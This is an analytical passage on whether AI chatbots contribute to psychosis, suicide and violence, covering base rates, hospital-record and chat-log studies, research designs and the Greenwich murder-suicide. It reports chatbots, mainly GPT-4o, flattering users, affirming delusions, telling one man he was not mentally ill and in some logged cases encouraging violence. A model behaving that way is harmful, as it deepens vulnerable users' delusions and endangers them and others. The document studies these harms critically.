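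A system that searches for something rare will also produce many false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some of them to catch enough real cases, but it gives no error rates. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 300 of every million weekly users are psychotic or manic and the system catches 240 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 in every 2,200 of the other users, that adds about 455 people, perhaps including a novelist drafting a manic character or a nurse asking about a patient. The system would then flag about 695 people per million, or about 0.07%, but only about a third of them would be psychotic or manic.

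The system could also miss people. The man in the hammer attack wrote that a neighbour was entering his flat, which sounds like an ordinary complaint about a burglar. Moreno-Küstner and colleagues (2018) estimated that about 0.4% of people have a psychotic disorder at any one time, more than five times OpenAI's figure. Many people with such a disorder are well on medication or write to ChatGPT about other things, so the gap doesn't mean that ChatGPT users are unusually healthy.

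The weekly figure also can't be converted into a yearly one without knowing how often the same users reappear. The yearly share would be 0.07% if the same users showed signs every week, but about 3.6% if different users did so each week. OpenAI published no earlier figure, so the estimate can't show whether such conversations were becoming more common. It also doesn't show whether the signs appeared before the person started using ChatGPT, which matters most for assessing causation.

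OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially, but it does not appear to have replaced them. Its safety update of May 2026, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, gives test results for newer models but no new estimate of how many users are in distress. A month earlier, STAT's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI's mental health threat* (2026) still used the October figures. OpenAI has since released a first report on teenagers' use, which Chakarian (2026) covered for the Los Angeles Times in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*.

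Both the models and the users have changed, so multiplying the old percentages by the latest user count would not give current figures. The count is also uncertain. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points out that the 1.2 billion weekly users OpenAI now reports may include people with several accounts or devices.

### How many deaths would coincide with chatbot use

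Official death counts are a more reliable starting point. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives a provisional total of 48,789 suicides in 2025. The FBI's homicide rate for that year was 4.1 per 100,000 people, according to KIRO 7's *Homicides dropped 18.1% in 2025 to the lowest rate since 1956* (2026). That is about 14,000 killings in a population of 341.8 million, the figure in the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). Death certificates give a somewhat higher number because, as USAFacts' *Analyst notes* explains, they measure something slightly different from police records.

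The share of American adults who use a chatbot in a given week is less certain. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025* found that 34% of people surveyed online in six countries, including the United States, had used a generative AI tool in the past week. Use has grown since, so 40% is a reasonable working assumption for the United States.

If chatbots had no effect, and people who die by suicide used them as much as everyone else, the calculation would be:

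- suicides among weekly users: 48,789 × 0.40 ≈ 19,500 a year, or about 375 a week;
- homicides committed by weekly users: 14,000 × 0.40 = 5,600 a year, or about 108 a week.

Each of those people would have a recent chat history that police could find. Most of the histories would presumably be about homework, recipes or work emails, but there would be so many that even a small proportion of disturbing ones would be enough for many news stories. At 30% weekly use, the expected numbers fall to 14,600 suicides and 4,200 homicides, and at 50% they rise to 24,400 and 7,000.

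The calculation applies an adult rate of use to all deaths, including those of children, and assumes one killer for each homicide victim, but these simplifications matter little. The assumption of equal use matters much more. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) describes people turning to chatbots during mental health crises, often in place of human help that is hard to reach. If 60% of the people who died by suicide had been weekly users, about 29,300 users would have died even if chatbots caused none of the deaths. But older men have a high suicide rate in the United States and probably use chatbots less than young adults do. If only 20% of those who died had been weekly users, the number would be about 9,800.

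A researcher who counted 25,000 suicides among weekly users, or 15,000, would therefore not have shown whether chatbots cause suicide or prevent it. The researcher would first need to know how much people with the same risk of suicide used chatbots.

Suicidal conversations are also much more common than suicides. *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* cites an estimate that 2.9 million Americans aged 12 or over attempted suicide in 2024, about 60 for every person who died by suicide. If 40% of them used a chatbot weekly, as assumed above, that would be nearly 1.2 million people. Investigators see the chat logs of people who died, but rarely those of the far larger number who wrote similar things and survived.

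### How much harm could national totals hide?

KFF's *Suicide Deaths* reports that American suicides peaked at 49,476 in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, and have fallen slightly since. Homicides fell by 18.1% in 2025. These totals would hardly change even if chatbots seriously endangered a small group of users, so the declines don't show that chatbots do little harm.

Let D be the number of deaths expected among users if chatbots had no effect. Suppose that chatbots multiply the risk by R for a fraction f of users and do nothing to the rest. If the affected users started with average risk, the number of deaths becomes:

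D × (1 − f) + D × f × R = D × [1 + f × (R − 1)]

Deaths among users therefore rise by a proportion of f × (R − 1). If chatbots double the risk for 1% of users, R is 2 and f is 0.01, so deaths rise by 1%. The table applies this formula to the 19,500 suicides expected among weekly users.

| Users affected | Risk multiplied by | Rise among users | Extra suicides a year | Rise in the US total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
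| 1% | 2 | 1% | 195 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 5 | 4% | 780 | 1.6% |
| 10% | 2 | 10% | 1,950 | 4% |
| 100% | 2 | 100% | 19,500 | 40% |

Nobody could detect 195 extra deaths in the national total, because chance alone typically moves a yearly count of about 49,000 by some 220, roughly its square root. Other influences are larger still. KFF suggests that the 988 crisis line, wider health benefits and distance from the pandemic may all have contributed to the fall in deaths since 2022. If talking to a chatbot at a bad moment lowered the risk for the remaining 99% of users by about 1%, that could also cancel the harm completely.

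If chatbots mainly affect people who were already at high risk, as most clinicians who have written about the problem suspect, f in the formula should be the affected group's share of the expected deaths, not its share of users. If 1% of users already accounted for 10% of the deaths, doubling their risk would add 1,950 suicides instead of 195. The larger figure is nearly three times the decline since 2022, though an improvement elsewhere could still hide it.

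Homicide totals are even less informative. If chatbots had added 1% to killings by weekly users, that would be 56 deaths, which would be hard to detect in 2025, when killings fell by about 3,100 from the year before. According to KIRO 7, the head of the Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank, called the cause of that fall "about as clear as a glass of milk".

Flat or falling totals rule out a large average effect. If chatbots had doubled the risk of suicide for all their users, the United States would have had about 19,500 more suicides a year, too many for any plausible improvement elsewhere to hide. A small average effect is still possible, and it may reflect a large effect on a few people.

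### Psychosis, drugs and violence

Base rates for psychosis, and for violence by people who have it, are more useful for the violent cases. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies from many countries and found 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 91,000 Americans would develop a psychotic disorder each year, and 36,000 of them would be weekly chatbot users if they used chatbots as much as other people. Among 800 million users worldwide, the same rate would mean about 4,000 new cases a week.

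The great majority of people with psychosis never seriously hurt anyone, and drugs and alcohol account for much of the extra violence among those who do. Fazel, Gulati and colleagues (2009), in *Schizophrenia and Violence*, combined 20 studies covering 18,423 people with schizophrenia and other psychoses. Compared with the general population, people with psychosis had about 2.1 times the odds of violence if they did not misuse drugs or alcohol, and 8.9 times the odds if they did. The higher figure was roughly the same as for people who misused drugs or alcohol without psychosis.

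In a Swedish study, *Schizophrenia, Substance Abuse, and Violent Crime* (Fazel, Långström and colleagues, 2009), 27.6% of patients with schizophrenia who also misused substances had committed at least one violent crime, compared with 8.5% of patients with schizophrenia who did not misuse substances and 5.3% of the general population. Among siblings of the patients who misused substances, 17.9% of those without schizophrenia had committed a violent crime. Upbringing or inherited traits therefore explain part of the apparent effect of the illness and the drugs. They could confound a comparison between heavy chatbot users and other people in the same way.

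Amphetamine in the blood of a psychotic attacker is therefore important evidence, but it doesn't prove that the illness and the drug alone were enough to cause the attack. Even in the Swedish group with the highest rate, more than 70% had no recorded violent crime, so something else must have distinguished those who did.

Untreated psychosis carries a much higher risk of homicide than treated psychosis. *Rates of Homicide During the First Episode of Psychosis and After Treatment* (Nielssen and Large, 2010) combined ten studies and found that 38.5% of homicides by people with psychosis happened during a first episode, before any treatment. The rate was about one homicide for every 629 first episodes. After treatment, it was about one homicide a year for every 9,090 patients.

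Together, these rates give a rough estimate of the number of coincidences most like the cases in the news. If 36,000 weekly chatbot users in the United States have a first episode of psychosis each year and one in 629 kills someone before treatment, they would commit about 58 homicides a year, or slightly more than one a week, even if chatbots contributed to none of them. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because it applies international averages to one country. Only some of those 58 people would have discussed their delusions with a chatbot, and nobody knows how many.

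First episodes also seem to be common among the psychoses that clinicians connect with chatbots, making up 61% of such cases at one large medical centre (Dolan, 2026, *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*). This could mean that people becoming ill for the first time are especially vulnerable to chatbots, or just that they are younger and use them more. The homicide rates also suggest that a chatbot could contribute to violence without ever mentioning it, by delaying treatment of a first episode and so prolonging the period in which homicide is most likely. Shah and Morrin's patient gave ChatGPT's advice as a reason for refusing an antipsychotic.

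### What the sceptics get right

Sceptics argue that coincidence could explain the reported cases. Psychosis is common enough that thousands of chatbot users must develop it every month. Lonely and sleepless people are at higher risk of psychosis and may also use chatbots more, so there should be even more coincidences than if everyone used chatbots equally. Many of those who fell ill would have met some other trigger without chatbots. The subject of a delusion is also weak evidence of its cause, since people with psychosis have believed for generations that radios and televisions were sending them messages. On this view, a few dozen published cases show only that doctors and journalists have started to look for them.

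This is a strong argument against inferring a new epidemic from a case series, a collection of similar cases without a comparison group. One example is the psychiatrist Keith Sakata's dozen patients, whom he described in Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*. All twelve had been admitted to hospital with severe psychotic symptoms after recent, obsessive chatbot use, and many had other risk factors such as mental illness, drug use or infection. But Sakata selected them for their chatbot use, so the fact that they shared it is not evidence that it caused their psychosis. It would be more informative to know how many of his other patients used chatbots just as much.

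Sakata says that AI "isn't causing psychosis" but is speeding it up and making it more severe. He compares it to cigarettes, which raise the risk of lung cancer without causing it in every smoker. But cigarettes do cause lung cancer, so the comparison doesn't fit his claim that AI isn't a cause. Hastening an illness also counts as causing it, which weakens both his claim and the sceptics' point about other triggers.

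The argument is also much weaker against a particular case with detailed logs. A base rate can be used to estimate roughly how many coincidences to expect, but not to identify which cases they are. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 suicides among chatbot users, 100 would not have happened without the chatbot. Without further evidence about one of these deaths, the chance that the chatbot was a but-for cause is 1%. But the logs might show that the chatbot urged the person to hide a suicide plan from their family. If such replies appear in 30 of the 100 deaths that depended on the chatbot and in 10 of the other 9,900, the chance for a death with such logs is 75% (30 of 40).

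All those numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how many of the other 9,900 people received similar replies, which is the hardest number to find. If 99 of them had, the chance would be only 23%. A shocking transcript is strong evidence only if such transcripts are rare among people whose deaths did not depend on a chatbot. Researchers are beginning to study patient records and chat logs, but a lawyer with a single transcript usually has nothing to compare it with. OpenAI already looks for suicidal conversations in ChatGPT's traffic, so it could count how often its models have given a particular kind of dangerous reply, though it would need death records to find out what happened to the people who received it.

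## Studies of patient records, user reports and chat logs

Researchers outside the chatbot companies can't search ChatGPT's traffic, so they have worked from notes that hospital staff wrote, reports from people who say a chatbot harmed them, and chat logs that users donated. There isn't much of this research yet. Of the 119 articles in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, only seven were about psychosis. None of the studies below estimates how much chatbot use changes the risk of violence.

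### Two searches of hospital notes

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers looked for words related to AI, kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, and read the notes, which left 73 people. For 17 of them, the chatbot use was neutral, such as looking up recipes. For 28, AI featured in a delusion but the notes recorded no chatbot use. For the other 28, or 0.013% of all the patients, the notes described chatbot use that made the psychosis worse. The paper calls these last 28 cases "AI psychosis". Unlike "AI-associated psychosis", this label includes a judgment about cause, which two raters made using only what clinicians had written in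 the notes.

In this study, 61% of the cases were first psychotic episodes (17 of 28, compared with 3 of the 17 neutral users). But 24 of the 28 patients had a history of outpatient psychiatric treatment, so at least 13 of the 17 in a first episode did too. Staff may also take a fuller history from someone who is psychotic for the first time, and so hear about chatbot use more often.

Only one of the 28 had a diagnosis of substance-induced psychosis, but the study did not count drug use, so some of the other 27 may also have taken drugs. A doctor who has already attributed an episode to methamphetamine also has less reason to write about ChatGPT.

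The raters sorted the 28 cases into the four roles that Flathers, Roux and Torous proposed. They found 18 amplifiers, six objects, three catalysts and no co-authors, and could not place one case. The small number of catalysts fits Torous's view that chatbots seldom make healthy people ill. The raters probably found no co-authors because clinicians' notes rarely quote the conversations in which a chatbot helped to build a story.

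The study's main bias is that it counts patients only if someone asked about chatbots or the patient brought them up, and a clinician then recorded it. The study therefore misses many people who used a chatbot while psychotic, but it may also include some whose psychosis would have been as bad without one. Bergson and colleagues say that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimates for possible psychosis or mania. But their figure is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of users and messages in a single week, so the similarity means little.

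Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group at Aarhus University in Denmark did a similar search but counted more kinds of harm. According to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, they screened more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings. The search found 126 patients. The researchers judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them, most often by worsening delusions (11 patients). Six had worse suicidal thoughts or had asked about methods of self-injury, and five with eating disorders had used a chatbot to count calories. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

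Comparing 38 with 32 does not show the balance of harm and benefit, because staff are more likely to write about a chatbot that worries them. Aarhus University's *New research* says the study shows a risk of worsening for people with mental illness who use chatbots, but says further down that the study does not document a direct causal relationship. The later statement is the accurate one. Notes about possible harm became more common over the period, and Østergaard attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff. He also thinks the records show only a small part of the problem. He could be right, but neither hospital study compared patients who used chatbots with similar patients who did not.

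### The 185 reports and the limits of a case series

The Human Line Project, a support group for people who say that chatbots harmed them or their relatives, collected accounts through its website from August 2025 to February 2026. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of them, 95 from affected people and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Pairs of clinicians rated every account. They judged that 102 involved delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Five accounts described harm to other people and four described a death by suicide. Sixty of the 185 (32.4%) mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis.

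This is a case series, so it can't show how often such conversations are followed by harm. ChatGPT alone had about 900 million weekly users, and nobody knows how many of them had similar conversations and came to no harm. The series also has no comparison group. Chatbots validated the user's beliefs in 49% of the delusional cases, but the series doesn't show how often they validated the odd beliefs of users who stayed well.

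The people in the series also selected themselves. Someone who blames a chatbot for a breakdown may look for a support group for chatbot users. Someone with the same chat history probably won't if they blame cannabis, or if they still believe the chatbot is a conscious being in need of rescue. The series therefore can't show whether chatbots matter more or less than drugs, because who was in it depended partly on people's own opinions on that question.

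Publicity can change what people remember as well as whether they come forward. By the time the form opened, the *New York Times* had published a long article about users whose conversations with ChatGPT had severely worsened their mental health. A mother who has read it may recall her son's chatbot use more readily than his month of bad sleep. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* gives a similar caution about press reports, where claims that a user had become dependent on a chatbot often came from journalists or relatives rather than from any measurement.

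The dates could be misleading too. In the 86 accounts that gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that in April OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree, and that ChatGPT gained memory across conversations the same month. They add that the cluster may merely reflect growing use. The timing of the form may also explain it, because the form opened in August 2025 and people were most likely to report something recent.

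The figure of 32.4% for previous mental illness is the easiest to misuse, because it seems to imply that two thirds of the people had been well. The form for relatives and friends never asked about earlier diagnoses. Other answers also varied with what that form asked:

| Feature | First-hand accounts | Second-hand accounts | Did the second-hand form ask about it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% | No |
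| Loss of sleep | 18.9% | 12.2% | No |
| Belief that the AI was conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% | Yes |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% | Yes |

More than half of the people who wrote about themselves had a psychiatric history. This is a much better guide to how common such histories were than the combined figure, because the second-hand form did not ask about them. That form did not ask about drugs either, and Morrin and colleagues give no count of drug use. People with no reported psychiatric history or drug use may still have had either.

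The count of five cases of harm to others is also less certain than it looks. The paired raters agreed on 93.5% of accounts, but mainly because most accounts plainly described no such harm. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly, was only 0.27, the lowest for any item. The raters must have disagreed on about 12 accounts, more than twice the number finally counted, before a third rater resolved the disagreements.

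Combining collections of cases doesn't solve these problems. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) describes its material as 35 clinical cases, but the list includes opinion articles, a survey of 1,004 students and the whole Danish series, counted as a single case.

### Chat logs from 19 users

Chat logs do not depend on anyone's memory. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues obtained 391,562 messages from 19 people, most of them exchanged with GPT-4o. They defined 28 kinds of message, used Google's Gemini 3 to label every message, and checked 560 of the labels by hand. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance in 37.5% of the chatbots' messages.

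Two of the researchers read all 133 messages that Gemini had flagged as a user's violent thoughts, and confirmed 82. The chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of the confirmed cases. The paper says in one place that it encouraged violence in 33.3% of them (about 27) and in another that it did so in 17% (about 14), without explaining the difference. In one case where it encouraged violence, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested trying to resurrect her first, and told him that if he still wanted to "burn them" afterwards, he should do it with her beside him.

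That reply is alarming whatever the overall rate is. But the percentages count messages rather than people, so one user who kept returning to the subject could account for many of the 82. The 19 users came largely from the Human Line Project and news stories, and Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusion. They had no logs from users who stayed well, so they can't say how often GPT-4o told ordinary users that a business plan would change the world.

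In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the order of messages in almost the same logs to test whether the chatbots were influencing the users or only echoing them. They relied on Granger causality, in which one series of events "Granger-causes" another if including it improves predictions of the other's future over those based on the other's own past alone. They fitted a model in which each side's delusional messages could make the other side's more likely. It fitted much better than the same model without the chatbot's influence on the user.

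In the model, a delusional message raises the log-odds of further delusional messages, and the effect fades with each turn *t*. For a typical user in the sample, the estimates were:

- user's effect on the chatbot: 5.68 × e^(−1.51t)
- chatbot's effect on the user: 1.25 × e^(−0.86t)

The user's effect starts out far stronger than the chatbot's but fades faster. The two are equal after about 2.3 turns, when each is about 0.17 and raises the odds by less than a fifth. A single validating reply therefore has little lasting effect in this model, although replies that come close together add up. The largest average effect was the chatbot's on itself. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so, which suggests that starting a new conversation might sometimes have interrupted the pattern.

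Mehta and colleagues caution that Granger causality does not prove causation. A night without sleep or a dose of amphetamine could make a user's messages more delusional for hours, and the chatbot's replies would become more delusional too. Labelling errors are a subtler problem, because the labelling model missed about a fifth of the users' delusional messages. When it misses one, the chatbot's reply may still show that the user was deluded, and so help to predict the user's next message even if the reply had no effect on it. The statistical model assumes the labels are free of error, so it can't separate this from the chatbot's influence.

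Medical records could show whether the illness began before the chatbot use. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a study planned with Stanford that would examine patients' chat logs together with their treatment.

### Comparing users with other people

A cohort study starts with people who have not yet had the outcome, records who uses chatbots and how, and follows everyone to see who later has it. The relative risk is the rate of the outcome among heavy users divided by the rate among comparable people who use chatbots little or not at all.

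In a cohort study, researchers can control for confounders they have measured, such as age, earlier diagnoses or prescriptions, by matching people or adjusting the results. They can't do that for illegal drug use or loneliness if nobody recorded them. To reduce reverse causation, they can exclude people who already have symptoms and ignore illness that appears in the first few months of follow-up. But early psychosis can develop slowly, and some people will have started using chatbots heavily because of changes that no doctor had yet noticed.

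Comparing users of two different chatbots may be better than comparing users with non-users, who are becoming an unusual group. Moran and colleagues compared two stimulants this way in patients who all had ADHD, so the diagnosis could not explain the difference in psychosis.

The other difficulty is sample size. By a standard calculation using the rates of psychosis and homicide given earlier, a study would need to follow about 80,000 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk of psychosis. It would need more than half a million in each group to have the same chance of detecting a doubled risk of committing homicide.

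A case-control study avoids much of this by starting from the outcome and looking back. A forensic psychiatrist at the University of California, Davis, has in effect collected the cases for one. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* cites her account to the *New York Times* that, in two of about 30 people she evaluated in a year on violent felony charges, chatbot use intensified delusions before the crimes. Her figure has a denominator and is one of the few that start from violence rather than chatbot use. It still needs controls, such as psychotic patients of the same age who hurt nobody.

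Suppose researchers found 200 violent patients with psychosis and 800 non-violent ones, and that 60 of the violent patients and 120 of the others had used a chatbot intensively in the previous three months. The odds of intensive use would be 60 to 140 among the violent patients and 120 to 680 among the others, an odds ratio of about 2.4. Matching the patients on diagnosis and drug use would remove those two confounders. But police search the phones of patients who have attacked someone, not those of the comparison group. Unless the researchers measured chatbot use in the same way for everyone, for instance from account records, the odds ratio might reflect only this difference in searching.

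Estimates of risk can depend heavily on study design. *Drug Use Disorders and Violence* (Zhong, Yu and Fazel, 2020) combined 18 studies and found that people with drug use disorders had 2.7 times the odds of violence in cohort studies but 6.6 times in case-control studies. If chatbot research shows a similar gap, each side in a lawsuit will be able to cite a respectable study to support its case.

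### Comparing people with their own earlier days

A case-crossover study includes only people who had the event being studied, and each person serves as their own control. *The impact of alcohol among injury patients in Moshi, Tanzania* compares what injured patients drank in the six hours before the injury with what they drank 24 to 30 hours before and a week before, and analyzes injuries from violence separately.

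Researchers might compare attackers' chatbot use in the three days before an attack with their use over three days a month earlier. In a hypothetical group of 100 attackers, 20 used a chatbot heavily in both periods and 40 in neither. These 60 don't affect the estimate because their use didn't change. Another 30 used one heavily only in the days before the attack, and 10 only in the earlier period, so the odds ratio is 30 divided by 10, or 3.

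Comparing a person with themselves prevents confounding by anything that stays the same over the month, including genes, childhood, personality and a long-standing diagnosis, even if no one has measured it. Things that change during the month, such as a drug binge, a missed prescription or several nights without sleep, can still confound the comparison.

A case-crossover study does not remove reverse causation either, because a patient's illness may worsen between the two periods being compared. UCSF reports that Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who wrote up Ms. A's case, has a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming ill. A case-crossover study of such patients would find many more showers in the days before a crisis than a month earlier, and researchers could conclude that showers bring on psychosis. Heavy chatbot use in the days before an attack might likewise be a symptom.

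The case-crossover design also works best for short exposures with immediate effects. *A formal causal interpretation of the case-crossover design* gives the example of heart attacks within an hour of vigorous exercise. According to *A novel weighting method to remove bias from within-subject exposure dependency*, exposure in one period should affect the outcome in that period only. This condition is not met when a chatbot has helped to build a delusion over six weeks. In the hammer attack, the man was already chatting for hours a day a month before he attacked his neighbour, so he would be one of the people who contribute nothing to the estimate. Comparing May with February would capture the change in his chatbot use, but also the changes in his amphetamine use and sleep.

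Growth in chatbot use causes a further bias. If people in general chat more each month, an attacker will tend to have chatted more in the days before the attack than in earlier days, even if chatting does no harm. Several of the studies in *Self-controlled designs in pharmacoepidemiology involving electronic healthcare databases* failed to adjust for such a trend. Researchers can measure the trend in people who had no crisis and subtract it. A case-crossover study could then help answer a narrow question, such as whether an all-night session sets off violence in someone who is already deluded.

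### Model changes and outages

A change to a company's model can serve as a natural experiment because users don't choose when it happens. If harm rises when the company releases a more sycophantic version and falls when it withdraws that version, individual users' illnesses are unlikely to explain the pattern, because many users wouldn't be expected to fall ill at the same time.

OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update of April 2025 within days but kept the new memory feature, so comparing cases before and after the withdrawal could help to separate the effects of the two. However, the update was available too briefly for a small effect on psychosis to stand out. If it had doubled the risk for 1% of users, it would have added about 40 cases to the 4,000 or so expected each week anyway, and chance alone typically moves the weekly total by about 60. Many of those people would not have seen a doctor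 for months, by which time nobody could date the onset to a particular week.

A later, longer-lasting change came on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and made it ChatGPT's default model in place of GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users after an outcry. Researchers could therefore compare the change in psychiatric emergencies among free users, who lost GPT-4o, with the change among paying users. If emergencies fell by 10% among free users and 2% among paying users, the estimated effect of losing GPT-4o would be a reduction of eight percentage points. Lasting differences between the groups would cancel out, but the estimate would be reliable only if emergencies had been following similar trends in both groups beforehand, and only OpenAI knows which users were paying.

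*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February. Some users had come to treat the model as a companion or a substitute for a therapist. A rise in crises after its removal might therefore show harm from losing the model rather than from using it.

*Large Language Lovers* (2026), on a Reddit community for people with AI partners, is the closest thing to a published study of this kind. It uses an interrupted time series, a method that estimates whether a trend jumps on a given date and whether its slope changes afterwards. It looks for these changes in the mood and topics of each day's posts around the release of GPT-5. No study published by late 2026 appears to have applied the method to psychosis or violence.

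The Vanderbilt cases allow only a crude before-and-after comparison. Twenty-four of the 28 came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, compared with about 16 expected if the cases had been spread evenly over the study period. However, chatbot use and doctors' awareness of it were both growing, and either could explain the difference.

Outages are the easiest of these events to interpret, because they start without warning and affect every user. They would suit a study of hourly calls to crisis lines. But they usually last only hours, users can switch to another chatbot, and a belief formed over several weeks will outlast them.

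### Randomised trials

Random assignment addresses both confounders and reverse causation, because chance decides who uses the chatbot. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and saw more people in person. The groups did not differ significantly in emotional state. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and they knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers.

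If chatbot use makes people slightly lonelier, loneliness, like lost sleep, can be a mediator as well as a confounder, so studies should not simply adjust for it.

Trials like this can't measure violence. At the American homicide rate, the expected number of homicides by 625 people over two weeks is about 0.001, or about one in a trial a thousand times larger. An earlier trial by OpenAI and MIT, reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), also measured common outcomes such as loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use.

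Mehta and colleagues consider it unethical to experiment with chatbot behaviour to provoke delusions like those in their logs. Researchers could more safely offer patients who already use chatbots a version that doesn't validate delusions, and compare them with patients who carry on as before. Within a few months, they could measure how firmly patients in each group held their beliefs, how well they slept and whether they took their medication. This would test whether validation makes delusions worse, but not how often a worse delusion leads to an attack.

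## The Greenwich murder-suicide

On 5 August 2025, police checking on the residents of a house in Greenwich, Connecticut, found Suzanne Adams, 83, and her son Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, dead. Like the man in the hammer attack, Soelberg had a history of crises and had spent months telling a chatbot about people he thought were persecuting him. According to the Greenwich Free Press's *CT Office of Chief Medical Examiner* (2025), the medical examiner ruled Adams's death a homicide, caused by a blunt head injury and neck compression, and Soelberg's a suicide, caused by sharp-force injuries to the neck and chest.

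The date of the deaths is less certain. Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*, which covers the lawsuit by Adams's estate, gives 3 August, two days before the police arrived. Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*, from the lawyers for Soelberg's estate, gives 5 August, though that may only be the day the bodies were found. The difference matters because an investigator would want to know what Soelberg wrote to ChatGPT in his last hours, and whether he wrote anything after killing his mother.

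### What the public record contains

Police charges and Soelberg's own posts document part of his history. The rest comes from journalists and from allegations by the estates' lawyers. The fullest press account is The Wall Street Journal's *A Troubled Man, His Chatbot and a Murder-Suicide in Old Greenwich* (2025). Futurism's summary of it describes a history of alcoholism, aggressive outbursts and suicidality, and a restraining order that his former wife filed after they separated.

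| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Divorce, after which he moves in with his mother | Press reports and his estate |
| From 2018 | Declining mental health, unsafe drinking, suicidal actions | Alleged by his estate; the Journal also reports alcoholism and suicidality |
| June 2019 | Arrest for allegedly urinating in a woman's bag outside the police station | Police charge |
| July 2019 | Arrest after a report of a man ramming parked cars, one of them owned by someone with a protective order against him | Police charge |
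| September to October 2023 | Jaw surgery for bone tumours; doctors think cancer unlikely but have no diagnosis | His fundraising page |
| October 2024 | First public posts about AI | Reported by the Journal |
| Early 2025 | Start of hundreds of hours of conversation with GPT-4o | Alleged by his estate |
| 12 February 2025 | Arrest for drink-driving and leaving the scene | Police charge |
| Spring 2025 | Growing paranoia; he tells ChatGPT about a surveillance campaign | Reported by the Journal |
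| Not public | First suspicion of his mother, and ChatGPT's replies about her | Replies visible in his videos or quoted in the lawsuits |
| Late July 2025 | Posts a song with the words "I'm giving up on everything" | His Instagram account |
| 3 or 5 August 2025 | The deaths | Medical examiner for the causes; accounts differ on the date |

Police also found Soelberg in good health after someone reported him missing, according to an undated notice in the Greenwich Free Press, probably from early 2019. Nothing in this record from before 2025 describes a delusion. His arrests, drinking and suicidal acts show that he was in serious trouble, but they are not evidence that he already believed people were plotting against him. If his psychosis began at about 56, that is late enough for doctors to look for a physical cause, such as a brain disease, a medicine or alcohol withdrawal.

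The most obvious gap is toxicology. Neither the medical examiner's announcement nor the coverage of the lawsuits gives any results, so the February arrest is the latest dated sign of Soelberg's drinking. A blood test would cover only the hours before death and would need careful interpretation, because bacteria can produce alcohol in a body that has lain for two days in August. Toxicologists therefore also test fluid from the eye. A hair test would be more useful because it can show heavy drinking or drug use over several months. His Instagram profile mentioned bodybuilding and "alt meds", which would be a reason to test for more than the usual drugs, though it doesn't show that he took steroids or anything else that affects the mind. His prescriptions, his sleep and any psychiatric diagnosis are also missing from the public record.

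The chat record is incomplete too. Soelberg posted several hours of videos of himself scrolling through his ChatGPT conversations, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). In the conversations, ChatGPT tells him that he isn't mentally ill and affirms that people are conspiring against him. The public chats contain no specific discussion of killing himself or his mother. Adams's estate alleges that OpenAI has refused to hand over the full chat history.

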